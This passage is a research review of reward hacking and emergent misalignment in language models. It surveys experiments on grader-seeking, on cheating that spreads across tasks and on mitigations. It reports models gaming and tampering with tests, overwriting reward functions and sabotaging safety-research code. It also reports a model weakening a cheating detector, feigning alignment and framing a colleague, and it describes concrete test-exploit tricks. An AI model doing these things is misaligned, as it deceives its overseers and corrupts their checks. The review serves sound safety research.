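The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something more general than that trick. Redwood's staff independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi, which agrees with the measurement. But the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi might respond less to these because it comes from another company, so the two models' gaps are hard to compare directly.

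Training on coding tasks with one kind of grader taught both models to cheat, and the grader gap became very large in one of them. A flawed grader can therefore produce strong reward-seeking, at least on coding tasks, even when training is narrow.

### Looking for the effect in other models

OpenAI's o3 run is a single case, but Højmark and colleagues cite related signs in Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the internal activity behind it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Anthropic says the changes were mostly in style and presentation.

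The most direct attempt to repeat the o3 result failed. In December 2026, vigji, a participant in a training course for AI safety researchers, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, before and after its reinforcement learning. The preference for the grader did not increase as it had in o3. Olmo is well suited to such a check because, as Ai2's *Olmo 3* explains, the institute published the whole course of the model's development along with its training data. The two cases differ in several ways:

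| | o3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's leading reasoning model in early 2025, with unpublished weights | Open model from late 2025 |
| Comparison | Four checkpoints, early to late in reinforcement learning | Before and after reinforcement learning |
| Length of reinforcement learning | Not published | A later version, Olmo 3.1, had about three more weeks |
| Range of tasks | Not published | About 100,000 prompts in four domains |
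| Change in grader gap | Increased | No such increase |

The figures for Olmo's tasks come from *OlmoRL / GRPO*, an online summary of its training method. o3 may have trained for longer or on more kinds of task than Olmo. Either could explain the difference between them, and so could the models' abilities, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth.

The method may also have missed an effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work well. Even in their own experiments, models that could recite an implanted fact didn't always recall it during a task. Still, vigji's result is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. vigji released the code, the documents and every test output,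 so other researchers can check which explanation is right.

Olmo did become more aware of being tested. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) starts by comparing the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which had the same pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. Olmo 3.1 spent about three more weeks on reinforcement learning and mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. This matters for measurement because models that mention being tested tend to look safer on the tests than they otherwise would.

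Training before reinforcement learning also produced this awareness. Bharadwaj and Kirk used five safety tests to measure it throughout Olmo's training. The rate was about 1% in pretraining and rose substantially when the model learned to imitate good answers. It then collapsed when the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again in reinforcement learning. The kind of training could therefore matter as much as the amount. Together with vigji's result, this suggests that a model can talk more about tests without giving more weight to what graders want, though the two studies measured different things.

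### Reward or apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that current models pursue *apparent success*, meaning that they try to make their work look finished and well done, whether or not it is. Everyday examples of misconduct that Redwood collected suggest that a model might, for instance, play down a bug in its summary of a coding job. A model can do this with only a sense of what good work looks like, without a theory of how its developers train it.

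*2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that cheating by 2025's models is poor evidence that they pursue reward itself. One commenter doubted that o3 would seize control of its own reward signal if it could, and thought that o3 wants to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of coding work. But the commenter also thought that reinforcement learning could push more capable models at least partly towards pursuing whatever training favours, which would be dangerous for much the same reasons as pursuing reward itself.

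The grader gap helps distinguish between these descriptions. A program with loops looks as successful to a user as one with comprehensions, so a wish to impress users can't explain why late versions of o3 followed the grader's preference. A simple drive to finish the task doesn't fit the promise test either, because the model usually gave up finishing once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. At least on those tests, these versions seem to have adopted the grader's standard of success. But they had not yet gone through safety training, so Greenblatt could still be right about the models people use.

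Pursuing apparent success could earn reward on essays, support chats and code, because almost every grader of open-ended work gives better marks to work that looks finished. Training on more tasks would then spread this tendency as it spreads other shared errors, even in a model that never thinks about its grader. A contrastive test might miss it, because both copies would still make their work look good whatever they believed about quotation marks.

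### More training is not more tasks

None of these studies varied the number of tasks. The o3 experiments compared earlier and later points in one run, and Olmo 3.1 trained for longer on the same data as Olmo 3, so they are evidence about the amount of reinforcement learning. Under the selection argument, reward-seeking should grow during a long and varied run, but in the toy model of that argument it can also take over in a single environment.

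Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because tracking the grader earns high scores across many environments. Their results are consistent with this, and the rise in metagaming on tests unlike the training tasks suggests that such habits transfer. Yet a model trained only on o3's coding tasks might have developed the same grader gap, and testing this would require training such a model.

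Studies that vary the number of environments have so far measured ability. *Player-1* (2026), which trained a model to play computer games, comes closest to the right design. It started each run from the same checkpoint and divided a fixed budget of 25,600 attempts equally among 2, 4, 8 or 16 environments, so the attempts per environment fell from 12,800 with two to 1,600 with sixteen. It also found that the share of turns in which the model combined inputs, such as aiming while firing, rose from 64.7% to 93.2% over 100 training steps, although this habit was not explicitly rewarded. It did not measure whether the model had come to seek a high score for its own sake.

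*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on either 50 or 300 reasoning environments. The model's average benchmark score rose from 49.2 to 50.2 with 50 environments and to 50.4 with 300. Combining the same 50 environments into larger problems raised the score to 50.8, which was higher than with 300 separate environments. The number of environments was therefore a poor measure of how much useful variety the model got, and an experiment on reward-seeking would have the same problem.

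A direct test could combine the two methods. Researchers would train copies of one model on, say, 2, 16 and 128 environments with the same total compute, then measure the grader gap in each copy. Measuring it with one style choice and one rival authority would require only two more fine-tuned copies of each model. A second set of runs would hold compute per environment constant. A third would fix the number of tasks and vary the number of different graders, to test Mallen's prediction that the variety of graders matters more than the number of tasks.

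## How cheating learned on some tasks carries over to others

Suppose the four-task assistant has learned to store test answers when it writes code. Whether it also starts to cut corners in essays and support chats depends on what training has strengthened. There are three main possibilities:

- *A trick*: the assistant knows one exploit and uses it wherever it fits.
- *A habit of looking for flaws*: it works out how each task is scored and takes a shortcut if it finds one.
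- *A view of itself as a cheater*: it acts like the sort of assistant that cheats, even when nobody is keeping score.

These predict different behaviour on tasks the assistant has never practised:

| What carried over | A familiar flaw in a new task | An unfamiliar flaw | No score to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trick | Cheats | Works honestly | Behaves normally |
| A habit of looking for flaws | Cheats | Cheats | Behaves normally |
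| A view of itself as a cheater | Cheats | Cheats | Misbehaves in other ways |

If a model carries over only specific tricks from one task to another, one bad grader among a hundred mostly affects behavior on its own task. But if the model carries over a habit of looking for flaws in graders, every exploitable task reinforces that habit, and the model can cheat even on tasks whose own graders never rewarded cheating. Training can also make a model better at finding flaws without making it more inclined to look for them, so a good experiment measures both ability and inclination.

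### From a number puzzle to ordinary programming

In *Countdown-Code*, researchers at the University of Michigan trained language models on an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model returned two files, one containing its answer and the other the program that checked it, so it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The researchers used a separate calculation, which they kept out of training, to determine whether the answer was correct.

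The models first imitated about 15,600 worked solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini failed to find an answer, it occasionally cheated, and the researchers kept every solution that passed the flawed check, as developers commonly do. As a result, about 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, were cheats. The models then went through reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles, and by the end Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles. Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them.

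The researchers then tested three of the models on the HumanEval programming problems. They showed each model up to three of the tests for a problem and hid the rest. Another language model judged what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 0.03 before training to 0.38 after both stages, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 0.04 to 0.41. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 0.03 after imitation and reached 0.17 only after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from the LeetCode website, the final shares for the three models were between 0.10 and 0.14.

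A single trick can't explain why cheating carried over from the puzzle to the programming problems. On the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check, but on the programming problems, cheating usually meant writing code that fitted only the visible tests. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the score. But the programming problems used the same two-file layout as the puzzle, and the prompt again told the model that it would earn a reward only if the tests passed. The disposition therefore carried over to a different exploit in a very similar setting, which is a much smaller change than going from code to essays.

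Cheating rates varied widely across model families. Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated on the puzzle, even after imitating the same solutions, while Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. For Llama3.2-3B, at least, the low rate depended on seeing few cheats, since it rose to about 80% when cheats made up 5% or more of a smaller set of examples.

### Being able to cheat and being inclined to

EleutherAI's comparison of Qwen and GPT-OSS models more directly separates the ability to find exploits from the tendency to use them unprompted. When prompted to find exploits, fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits they had not been trained on. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

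The stage of training may explain why this result differs from that of the Qwen models that cheated on HumanEval. EleutherAI's figures come from fine-tuning alone, and Qwen3-8B, the most closely related of the puzzle-trained models, also had a rate of only 0.03 at that stage. Its rate rose after reinforcement learning rewarded it for its own successful cheats. Imitation may teach some models how to cheat without making them do it, although the two experiments also used different exploits and prompts.

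### Cheating across different kinds of task

Much of the research on more distant transfer uses *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset that Mia Taylor and colleagues built in 2025. It contains short, low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, in which the prompt reveals a flawed way of grading the answer. For example, a grader might score a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful", and the dataset's answer would repeat them many times. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained on these answers cheated in new ways in new environments.

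An earlier experiment trained a model on only one kind of cheating. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions that rewarded the wrong behaviour, such as agreeing with the user's opinions. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers per question and then trained on the highest-scoring one. On four other sets, which offered more serious opportunities to cheat, it cheated 2.6 times as often as before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a task about handling email to 19 points on one about choosing between pieces of code. The model also reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answer, as one would expect if it had learned a habit.

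In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on answers that agreed with the user's opinions. Cheating then increased on all the other sets except the email and code tasks, which were the least like the training questions. Cheating spread less far after this narrower training, but the two experiments used different training methods, so the number of task types may not be the reason.

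Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to cheat, whatever the training data contains. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that training on honest answers to the same kinds of question increased cheating in most settings. In their fine-tuning and prompting experiments, they therefore compared models given cheating examples with the better of two baselines, honest examples and no examples. The cheating examples still raised the rate of cheating by a factor of 1.3 to 2.

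*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) varied the number of exploitable domains. It trained a model to exploit a fixed reward model through flattery, padding or the gaming of code tests, either one at a time or all together:

| Training | Flattery | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| Code only | 58.7% | – |
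| Flattery only | – | 28.3% |
| All three domains | 68.9% | 59.7% |

The researchers infer that experience of exploitation accumulates across domains. The single-domain results show that cheating on code can increase flattery, and vice versa. But the model trained on all three domains had practised both behaviours in the table, so its higher rates may come from direct practice. The researchers would have had to test that model on a fourth domain to find out whether training on more domains increases transfer.

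Training on coding tasks had much less effect on cheating in text tasks in a November 2026 experiment. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b in exploitable coding environments. On one benchmark of impossible programming problems, whose tests contradict the instructions so that only a cheat can pass, the model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on a second coding benchmark and on the text tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*. The model had often cheated on the text tasks before training, which left less room for an increase. Even so, the small change on the second coding benchmark suggests that the model had learned habits tied to particular kinds of environment.

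*Maco-RL* (2026), which describes building a system that trains on a mix of tasks, reports that models recovered existing solutions left behind in their working environments. This happened in two training environments and on two benchmarks. The models may have carried the habit from one environment to the next, or each environment may have had a similar leak that was easy to find. The developers removed the leaks, which stopped the models from benefiting but didn't show which explanation was correct.

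### The curriculum study

In the best-known early study of this kind of transfer, published in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a sequence of tasks that were easy to game, starting with mild forms of cheating such as flattery. Some models went on to edit their own reward function, which none of the earlier tasks had involved. The result suggested that tolerating minor cheating could eventually lead a model to tamper with its reward.

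A follow-up from the same year, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, suggested that the progression is less dependable. It ran a similar curriculum three times with the standard way of generating training answers, and in two of the runs the model got no further than altering the rubric used to mark its work. When the model could instead make several attempts at a task within one conversation and reflect on each result, it went on to overwrite its reward function. The follow-up also found that OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, could game tasks through repeated attempts and reflection without any such curriculum. A model that tampers with its reward at the end of a curriculum may therefore have discovered the exploit during that task, and the earlier training may only have made it more willing to try.

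### Whether the model's character changes

If cheating on code changes how a model sees itself, teaching it an honest character beforehand might prevent that change, or the new self-image might override the honest one everywhere. Khursheed and colleagues tested this by training copies of gpt-oss-20b on a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They used invented documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked whether answers followed the constitution. The copies learned the constitution's other preferences thoroughly and cheated less than the original model on *School of Reward Hacks*, but they cheated about as often as the original on impossible coding tasks.

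Training in the exploitable coding environments then taught these copies to cheat on code as well. On the text tasks, however, they still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training, so their honesty training still had an effect outside the kind of task that rewarded cheating. This is hard to explain by a general change in the models' self-concept, and fits better with behaviour that depends on the setting.

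An honest character may also change how a model cheats. Khursheed and colleagues found that automated monitors caught a smaller share of their character-trained models' cheats on one coding benchmark, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. They also cite an experiment by Colognese and Ward, who trained models to have characters opposed to cheating. The models that learned to cheat anyway argued themselves into it more often, and more often left the cheating out of their written reasoning.

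### A common internal direction

If cheating on different tasks has a common cause inside the model, a change that suppresses it on code should also suppress it on text. Meek, Cox and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (October 2026). At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over passages from coding transcripts in which the model moved towards cheating, and separately over passages in which it declined to. The difference between the two averages gave them a *direction*, or pattern of change in the list, associated with cheating. They then shifted the model's internal state the opposite way as it reasoned.

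On impossible coding tasks, this could reduce cheating from 27% to zero without lowering the share of ordinary problems the model solved. The researchers then used the same direction on 309 text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*:

| Change to the model | Cheated | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 4% |
| Direction from coding, unchanged | 28% | 1% |
| Direction refitted with target sentences suited to the text tasks | 6% | 11% |

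The unchanged direction cut cheating on text by a third, so both kinds of task share something in the model's processing. But the researchers had to use 91 other text examples to find the right strength, which was four times the strength that had eliminated cheating on code. The refitted version still came from the coding transcripts, but the researchers optimised it to make the model favour short statements such as a refusal to cheat, and it produced more unusable answers.

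The direction may also represent more than cheating. When Meek and colleagues pushed the model towards it during story-writing, the characters lied more often. On code, pushing the model away from it also partly encouraged the model to stop working and submit what it had. The common element could therefore be closer to general honesty, or to a readiness to accept failure. Because the researchers intervened in a model that was already trained, their results don't show whether training it to cheat on code would have made it cheat more on text.

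*Adversarial Reward Auditing* looked inside the grader instead and found less in common between kinds of cheating. It used detectors to distinguish exploits from good answers based on a reward model's internal state. Their accuracy is the chance that a detector rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random good answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors trained on flattery worked fairly well on padding, and vice versa, with accuracies of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from the gaming of code tests reached only 0.55 to 0.62. In that grader, at least, flattery and padding resembled each other much more than either resembled cheating on code.

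### Whether sound tasks dilute the habit

Most training tasks have reasonably sound graders, so one might expect them to dilute whatever a model learns from the few that can be gamed. Suppose cheating raises the assistant's score by 0.3 on an exploitable task and lowers it by 0.1 on a sound one. If a fraction *e* of the tasks is exploitable, an assistant that must either always cheat or never cheat gains from cheating only when

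0.3*e* > 0.1(1 − *e*)

which means when *e* exceeds 25%. Below that, the sound tasks win. But an assistant that can tell its tasks apart can cheat on the exploitable ones alone, whatever the value of *e*, and adding sound tasks could then teach it when to cheat instead of teaching it not to.

No clean test of these two outcomes seems to exist. Such a test would keep the exploitable tasks fixed, add different numbers of tasks that can't be exploited, and measure cheating on new tasks with and without signs of a weak grader. Several experiments have done parts of this.

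The evidence for dilution comes mainly from *Countdown-Code*, which used sets of 2,000 example solutions and replaced honest ones with cheats to make up 5, 10 or 20% of each set. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 19% of the time if it had first been trained on the 5% set, and about 45–52% of the time if it had been trained on the 10% or 20% set. For Llama3.2-3B, a smaller share of cheats only delayed the rise in cheating. However, all the examples came from the same puzzle, and the loophole stayed open throughout reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore tested how honest examples affect the start of cheating, not the effect of adding tasks without loopholes.

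In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, mixing soundly scored questions into reinforcement learning did not reduce how much the models cheated on impossible coding tasks. These questions made up about a quarter of each training step and were graded against the constitution, and some were about not gaming a measure. They were short conversations, while the exploitable tasks had many steps and used software tools, so the models could easily tell them apart. The 2024 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo also found that cheating carried over when about half of the fine-tuning questions had sound scoring.

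Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, give a reason why clean examples can even strengthen a bad lesson. They trained Qwen3-8B on cheating answers from *School of Reward Hacks*, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. They mixed these with the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction, and kept the total at 970 examples. The table shows how often the model later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the grading-script instruction was present:

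| Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Only cheating answers | 6.7% |
| 20% cheating, 80% clean answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| 20% cheating, 80% general instructions | 9.7% |
| 20% cheating, 80% school mathematics | 6.0% |

Under the ordinary instruction, the misconduct rate for the mixture with similar tasks was 4.5%, close to the untrained model's 5% or less. The clean answers had taught the model to connect the behaviour with the instruction. The researchers measured misconduct beyond cheating, so this is only indirect evidence about how cheating spreads.

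Their explanation is that the cheating examples always combine a type of task with a cue, here the instruction, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with the behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the cue settle the matter. In their simplified model, the strength of the behaviour when the cue appears outside the training task is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n<sub>p</sub>* + *c*/(*a* + *q n<sub>c</sub>*))

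where *n<sub>p</sub>* is the number of bad examples, *n<sub>c</sub>* the number of clean ones and *q*, between 0 and 1, how similar the clean tasks are to the bad ones. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists connecting the behaviour with the task and with the cue. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and 5,000 bad examples, *L* is about 0.03 if there are no clean examples. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same task, but stays at 0.03 if those examples are unrelated. In an experiment with the same numbers of examples, where the behaviour was answering in German and the cue was a user's name, the rate rose from 0% to 72%.

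If reinforcement learning works similarly, a developer who repairs half of the coding graders may make it easier for the model to recognise the half that are still flawed. Adding unrelated tasks with sound graders would teach the model less about how to tell the two apart, but it may not remove the habit of cheating either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of deliberately insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Under 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned in every mixture. When the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code, the rate was 22.3% even with only a fifth of the training examples being insecure code, so a developer who tested only with standard questions would have missed the problem.

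Correcting the exploitable task itself has helped more clearly. In *Countdown-Code*, penalising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whenever it tampered with the puzzle's files reduced its later cheating on HumanEval from 0.38 to 0.15, and on LeetCode from 0.14 to 0.03. The penalty required only a program that compared the files before and after, and its effect carried over to tasks where cheating took a different form. Removing the cheats from the example solutions worked even better on the puzzle. Cheating there stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved more puzzles honestly than under any other remedy.

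## How narrow bad training leads to broad misconduct

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. For example, training that leads an assistant to store test answers might also lead it to lie to customers or sabotage its developers' work, which would be far more worrying. Emergent misalignment is the clearest evidence that training on one task can change a model's conduct on tasks where cheating brings no reward.

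### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first case in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

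A copy trained on similar code stayed well behaved if the users in its training data had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. The change seems to depend on the assistant acting maliciously, which it does when it secretly gives people unsafe code but not when it helps a teacher.

Betley and colleagues also varied the number of distinct examples while keeping the number of training steps the same. Models that saw 500 examples many times became much less misaligned than models that saw all 6,000, so more varied examples of a single fault led to broader misconduct.

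### Why a general change can be cheaper

The leading explanation is that fitting the bad examples takes a smaller change to the model if its overall character shifts than if it learns a narrow rule. Pretraining has already taught the model what malicious people write, so it can learn to give bad medical advice by becoming more malicious in general. To give bad advice only about medicine, it would also have to learn to treat medicine differently from other topics.

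Suppose, using illustrative values, that the misconduct in an answer is 2*u* + *v* on medical questions and 2*u* on all others, where *u* is the change in general character and *v* is the change in a rule about medicine. Character counts double because the model already represents it strongly. Training must bring misconduct on medical questions to 1, and it favours the solution with the smallest total change, *u*² + *v*².

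The best solution is *u* = 0.4 and *v* = 0.2, with a total change of 0.2. Using the medical rule alone would require *v* = 1, a total change five times as large. With the best solution, the model's misconduct on every other subject is 0.8, although its training included no bad answers outside medicine.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared general and narrow solutions directly. According to the summary of their result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach, by measures of both efficiency and stability.

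Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution that ordinary training might reach by another route. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate in different patterns, which can push a model from one solution to another. They wanted a run that had learned the financial advice at least as well as some other run but behaved better on unrelated questions. The differences they found shrank as they asked more questions, and none was large enough to matter. In most of their experiments with other models and data, a closer fit to the bad examples went with worse behaviour elsewhere. The search covered only one model and one dataset, so it may have missed narrow solutions.

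### How general the change is

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model takes on a new character. They used the model's internal representations from before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test questions lay from the bad training examples. The farther away a question was, the less the fine-tuned model tended to misbehave, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Misconduct showed no such pattern when they instead prompted a model to be evil.

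The format of the training data, as well as its content, affected how much models misbehaved. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, without changing the substance. Models trained on the code versions misbehaved an average of 52.5% less than those trained on the advice versions.

They also compared the internal directions associated with misconduct in models trained on different datasets. In Olmo models, the directions from training on medical advice and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it behave worse. Broad misconduct may therefore take several forms, each tied to the data that produced it.

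This version implies that bad habits learned in coding mainly carry over to tasks that resemble coding, which makes narrow training less alarming. It offers less reassurance about broad training, because if a model learns to misbehave in code, essays and chats, most new tasks will resemble at least one of them.

Some apparent misalignment may also come from fine-tuning itself. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers from a chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misconduct, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. *Position* (2026) trained a model to have unusual but harmless tastes, and 5.88% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. The figure was 4.52% for a second set of tastes, and an earlier study of deliberately bad code had found 4.01%. Because harmless training can produce rates this low, they are weak evidence that a model has learned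 malice.

Small features of the data can also make a cure look more effective than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a handful of good examples cured a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on differences in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures eight kinds of misconduct separately and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one in the same format. It also tracks whether the model has simply become less capable.

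### Cheating in Anthropic's coding environments

Betley and colleagues trained their model to imitate bad answers. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model could also become broadly misaligned by learning to cheat in reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models.

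The researchers first told a pretrained model about three exploits, either in its prompt or through invented documents. One exploit ended the program before any test could fail, another returned an object that counted as equal to everything, and the third altered the test report. The model then learned to use the exploits, and at about the same time it behaved worse on tests of wider misconduct.

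According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to be aligned. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned that it wanted to break into Anthropic's servers, then said that it wanted to help people. In another test, the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own study. It tried to sabotage that code in 12% of cases, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, and weakened a tool for detecting cheating.

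CyberScoop describes a model that refused an offer that might have freed it from its safety constraints, because it judged the risk of getting caught too high. A model like this can refuse for the wrong reason, so counting refusals would miss some misconduct.

Standard safety training, which rewarded good answers in conversation, fixed only part of the problem. The model then behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in programming tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked better:

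- *Preventing the cheating.* A model that never learned to exploit the graders did not develop the wider misconduct.
- *Varying the safety training.* Rewarding good behaviour in a wider range of situations, instead of mostly in ordinary chats, corrected behaviour that the standard training had left alone.
- *Inoculation prompting.* During training, the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. Wider misconduct fell by 75–90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts.

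The second remedy directly supports using broader training. Safety training had covered only a narrow range of situations, and the misconduct persisted in those it left out.

Inoculation prompting reduces misconduct by changing what the cheating means. As Anthropic explains it, developers ask for the bad behaviour during training and leave the request out when people use the model. In the coding environments, a model that cheated with permission was following instructions. Strict warnings against cheating increased the misconduct, presumably because the model then learned to cheat in defiance of its instructions. The same exploits and rewards thus produced very different models depending on the instructions, much as insecure code did in the experiment with a security class.

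### Attempts to repeat the result

Anthropic's models and environments are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families and the same three exploits. Most of the models learned to cheat reliably, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent.

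The team averaged six tests into one score. With information about the exploits in the prompt, the most misaligned models scored between 4.0% and 6.4%. With invented documents, the Olmo models scored between 5.7% and 12.8%, while neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat. One test contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the highest score. In that test, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules, and the model did so in 65% of trials.

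Some of the misconduct came before any cheating, because the documents alone made the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models more misaligned. Anthropic had not found this in its own experiment. When the researchers accidentally combined documents and prompts, three models became more misaligned, but GPT-OSS-120B became less so.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a much clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and told it how to get round the tests. Five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a misconduct scale that combines ten measures. Runs in a repaired version of the environment showed less misconduct. Runs with inoculation prompts also showed less, scoring about the same as models that had never learned to cheat, but Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

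Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than every run without the documents. Its stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted how learning to cheat would affect it.

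Reinforcement learning alone has produced models that cheat persistently but show almost no sign of broader misconduct. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 in a varied set of exploitable coding environments without telling them about any exploits, and the models found their own. At one point, gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models cheated more in unfamiliar environments and sought reward more often.

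However, their scores stayed close to zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except on a test about disrupting a monitor, which Kimi had sometimes failed before the training too. Strict warnings did not bring out the misconduct either. When the researchers introduced a prompt partway through training that condemned cheating, the reward dipped and then recovered, but behaviour elsewhere hardly changed.

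| Experiment | Models | How they learned about exploits | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Prompt or documents | On all the main tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompt or documents | On some tests and in some models |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Prompt or documents | Clear increase |
| Reinforcement learning alone | gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 | Trial and error | Almost none |

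Researchers have also described earlier, unpublished attempts that failed, so the published record may make emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning look more common than it is.

### Why some cheats stay well behaved

One proposed explanation is the variety of exploits. A model may learn that it is the kind of model that cheats if the same three tricks work everywhere, but may instead learn a set of techniques if each environment needs a different trick. More variety would then protect against broad misconduct. This fits the two experiments, since the UK experiment had three exploits and the one with reinforcement learning alone had many.

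But Betley and colleagues found that more varied examples of insecure code made misconduct spread further. The two findings could both be right, because all the insecure code involved the same deception, while the exploits called for different skills. The result of the experiments with few exploits may also be due to their models having read, before they cheated, prompts or documents that described cheating as a single kind of behaviour.

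A narrow range of tasks could instead limit how far cheating spreads. Almost all the environments in the experiment that used only reinforcement learning involved software, and the models cheated less on other tasks. Perhaps a model learns to cheat in general only if it also cheats on essays and conversations during training. None of the experiments tested this by adding other kinds of tasks while keeping the model and the total amount of training the same.

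Earlier safety training might also protect a model. GPT-OSS and Kimi had already undergone extensive training before release, whereas the UK team started with Olmo models from earlier stages of development, and these became the most misaligned. But earlier safety training doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct became clearly misaligned despite its safety training, and both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 became broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples.

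It is also possible that the misconduct was there but appeared only in settings like those in training. This happened in Anthropic's model after safety training in chats. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o, which looked well behaved until a question resembled its training data. Li and colleagues' results on distance also support this explanation. The near-zero scores after reinforcement learning alone are evidence against a strong general change of character, but they cannot rule out a fault that only the original coding prompts would reveal.

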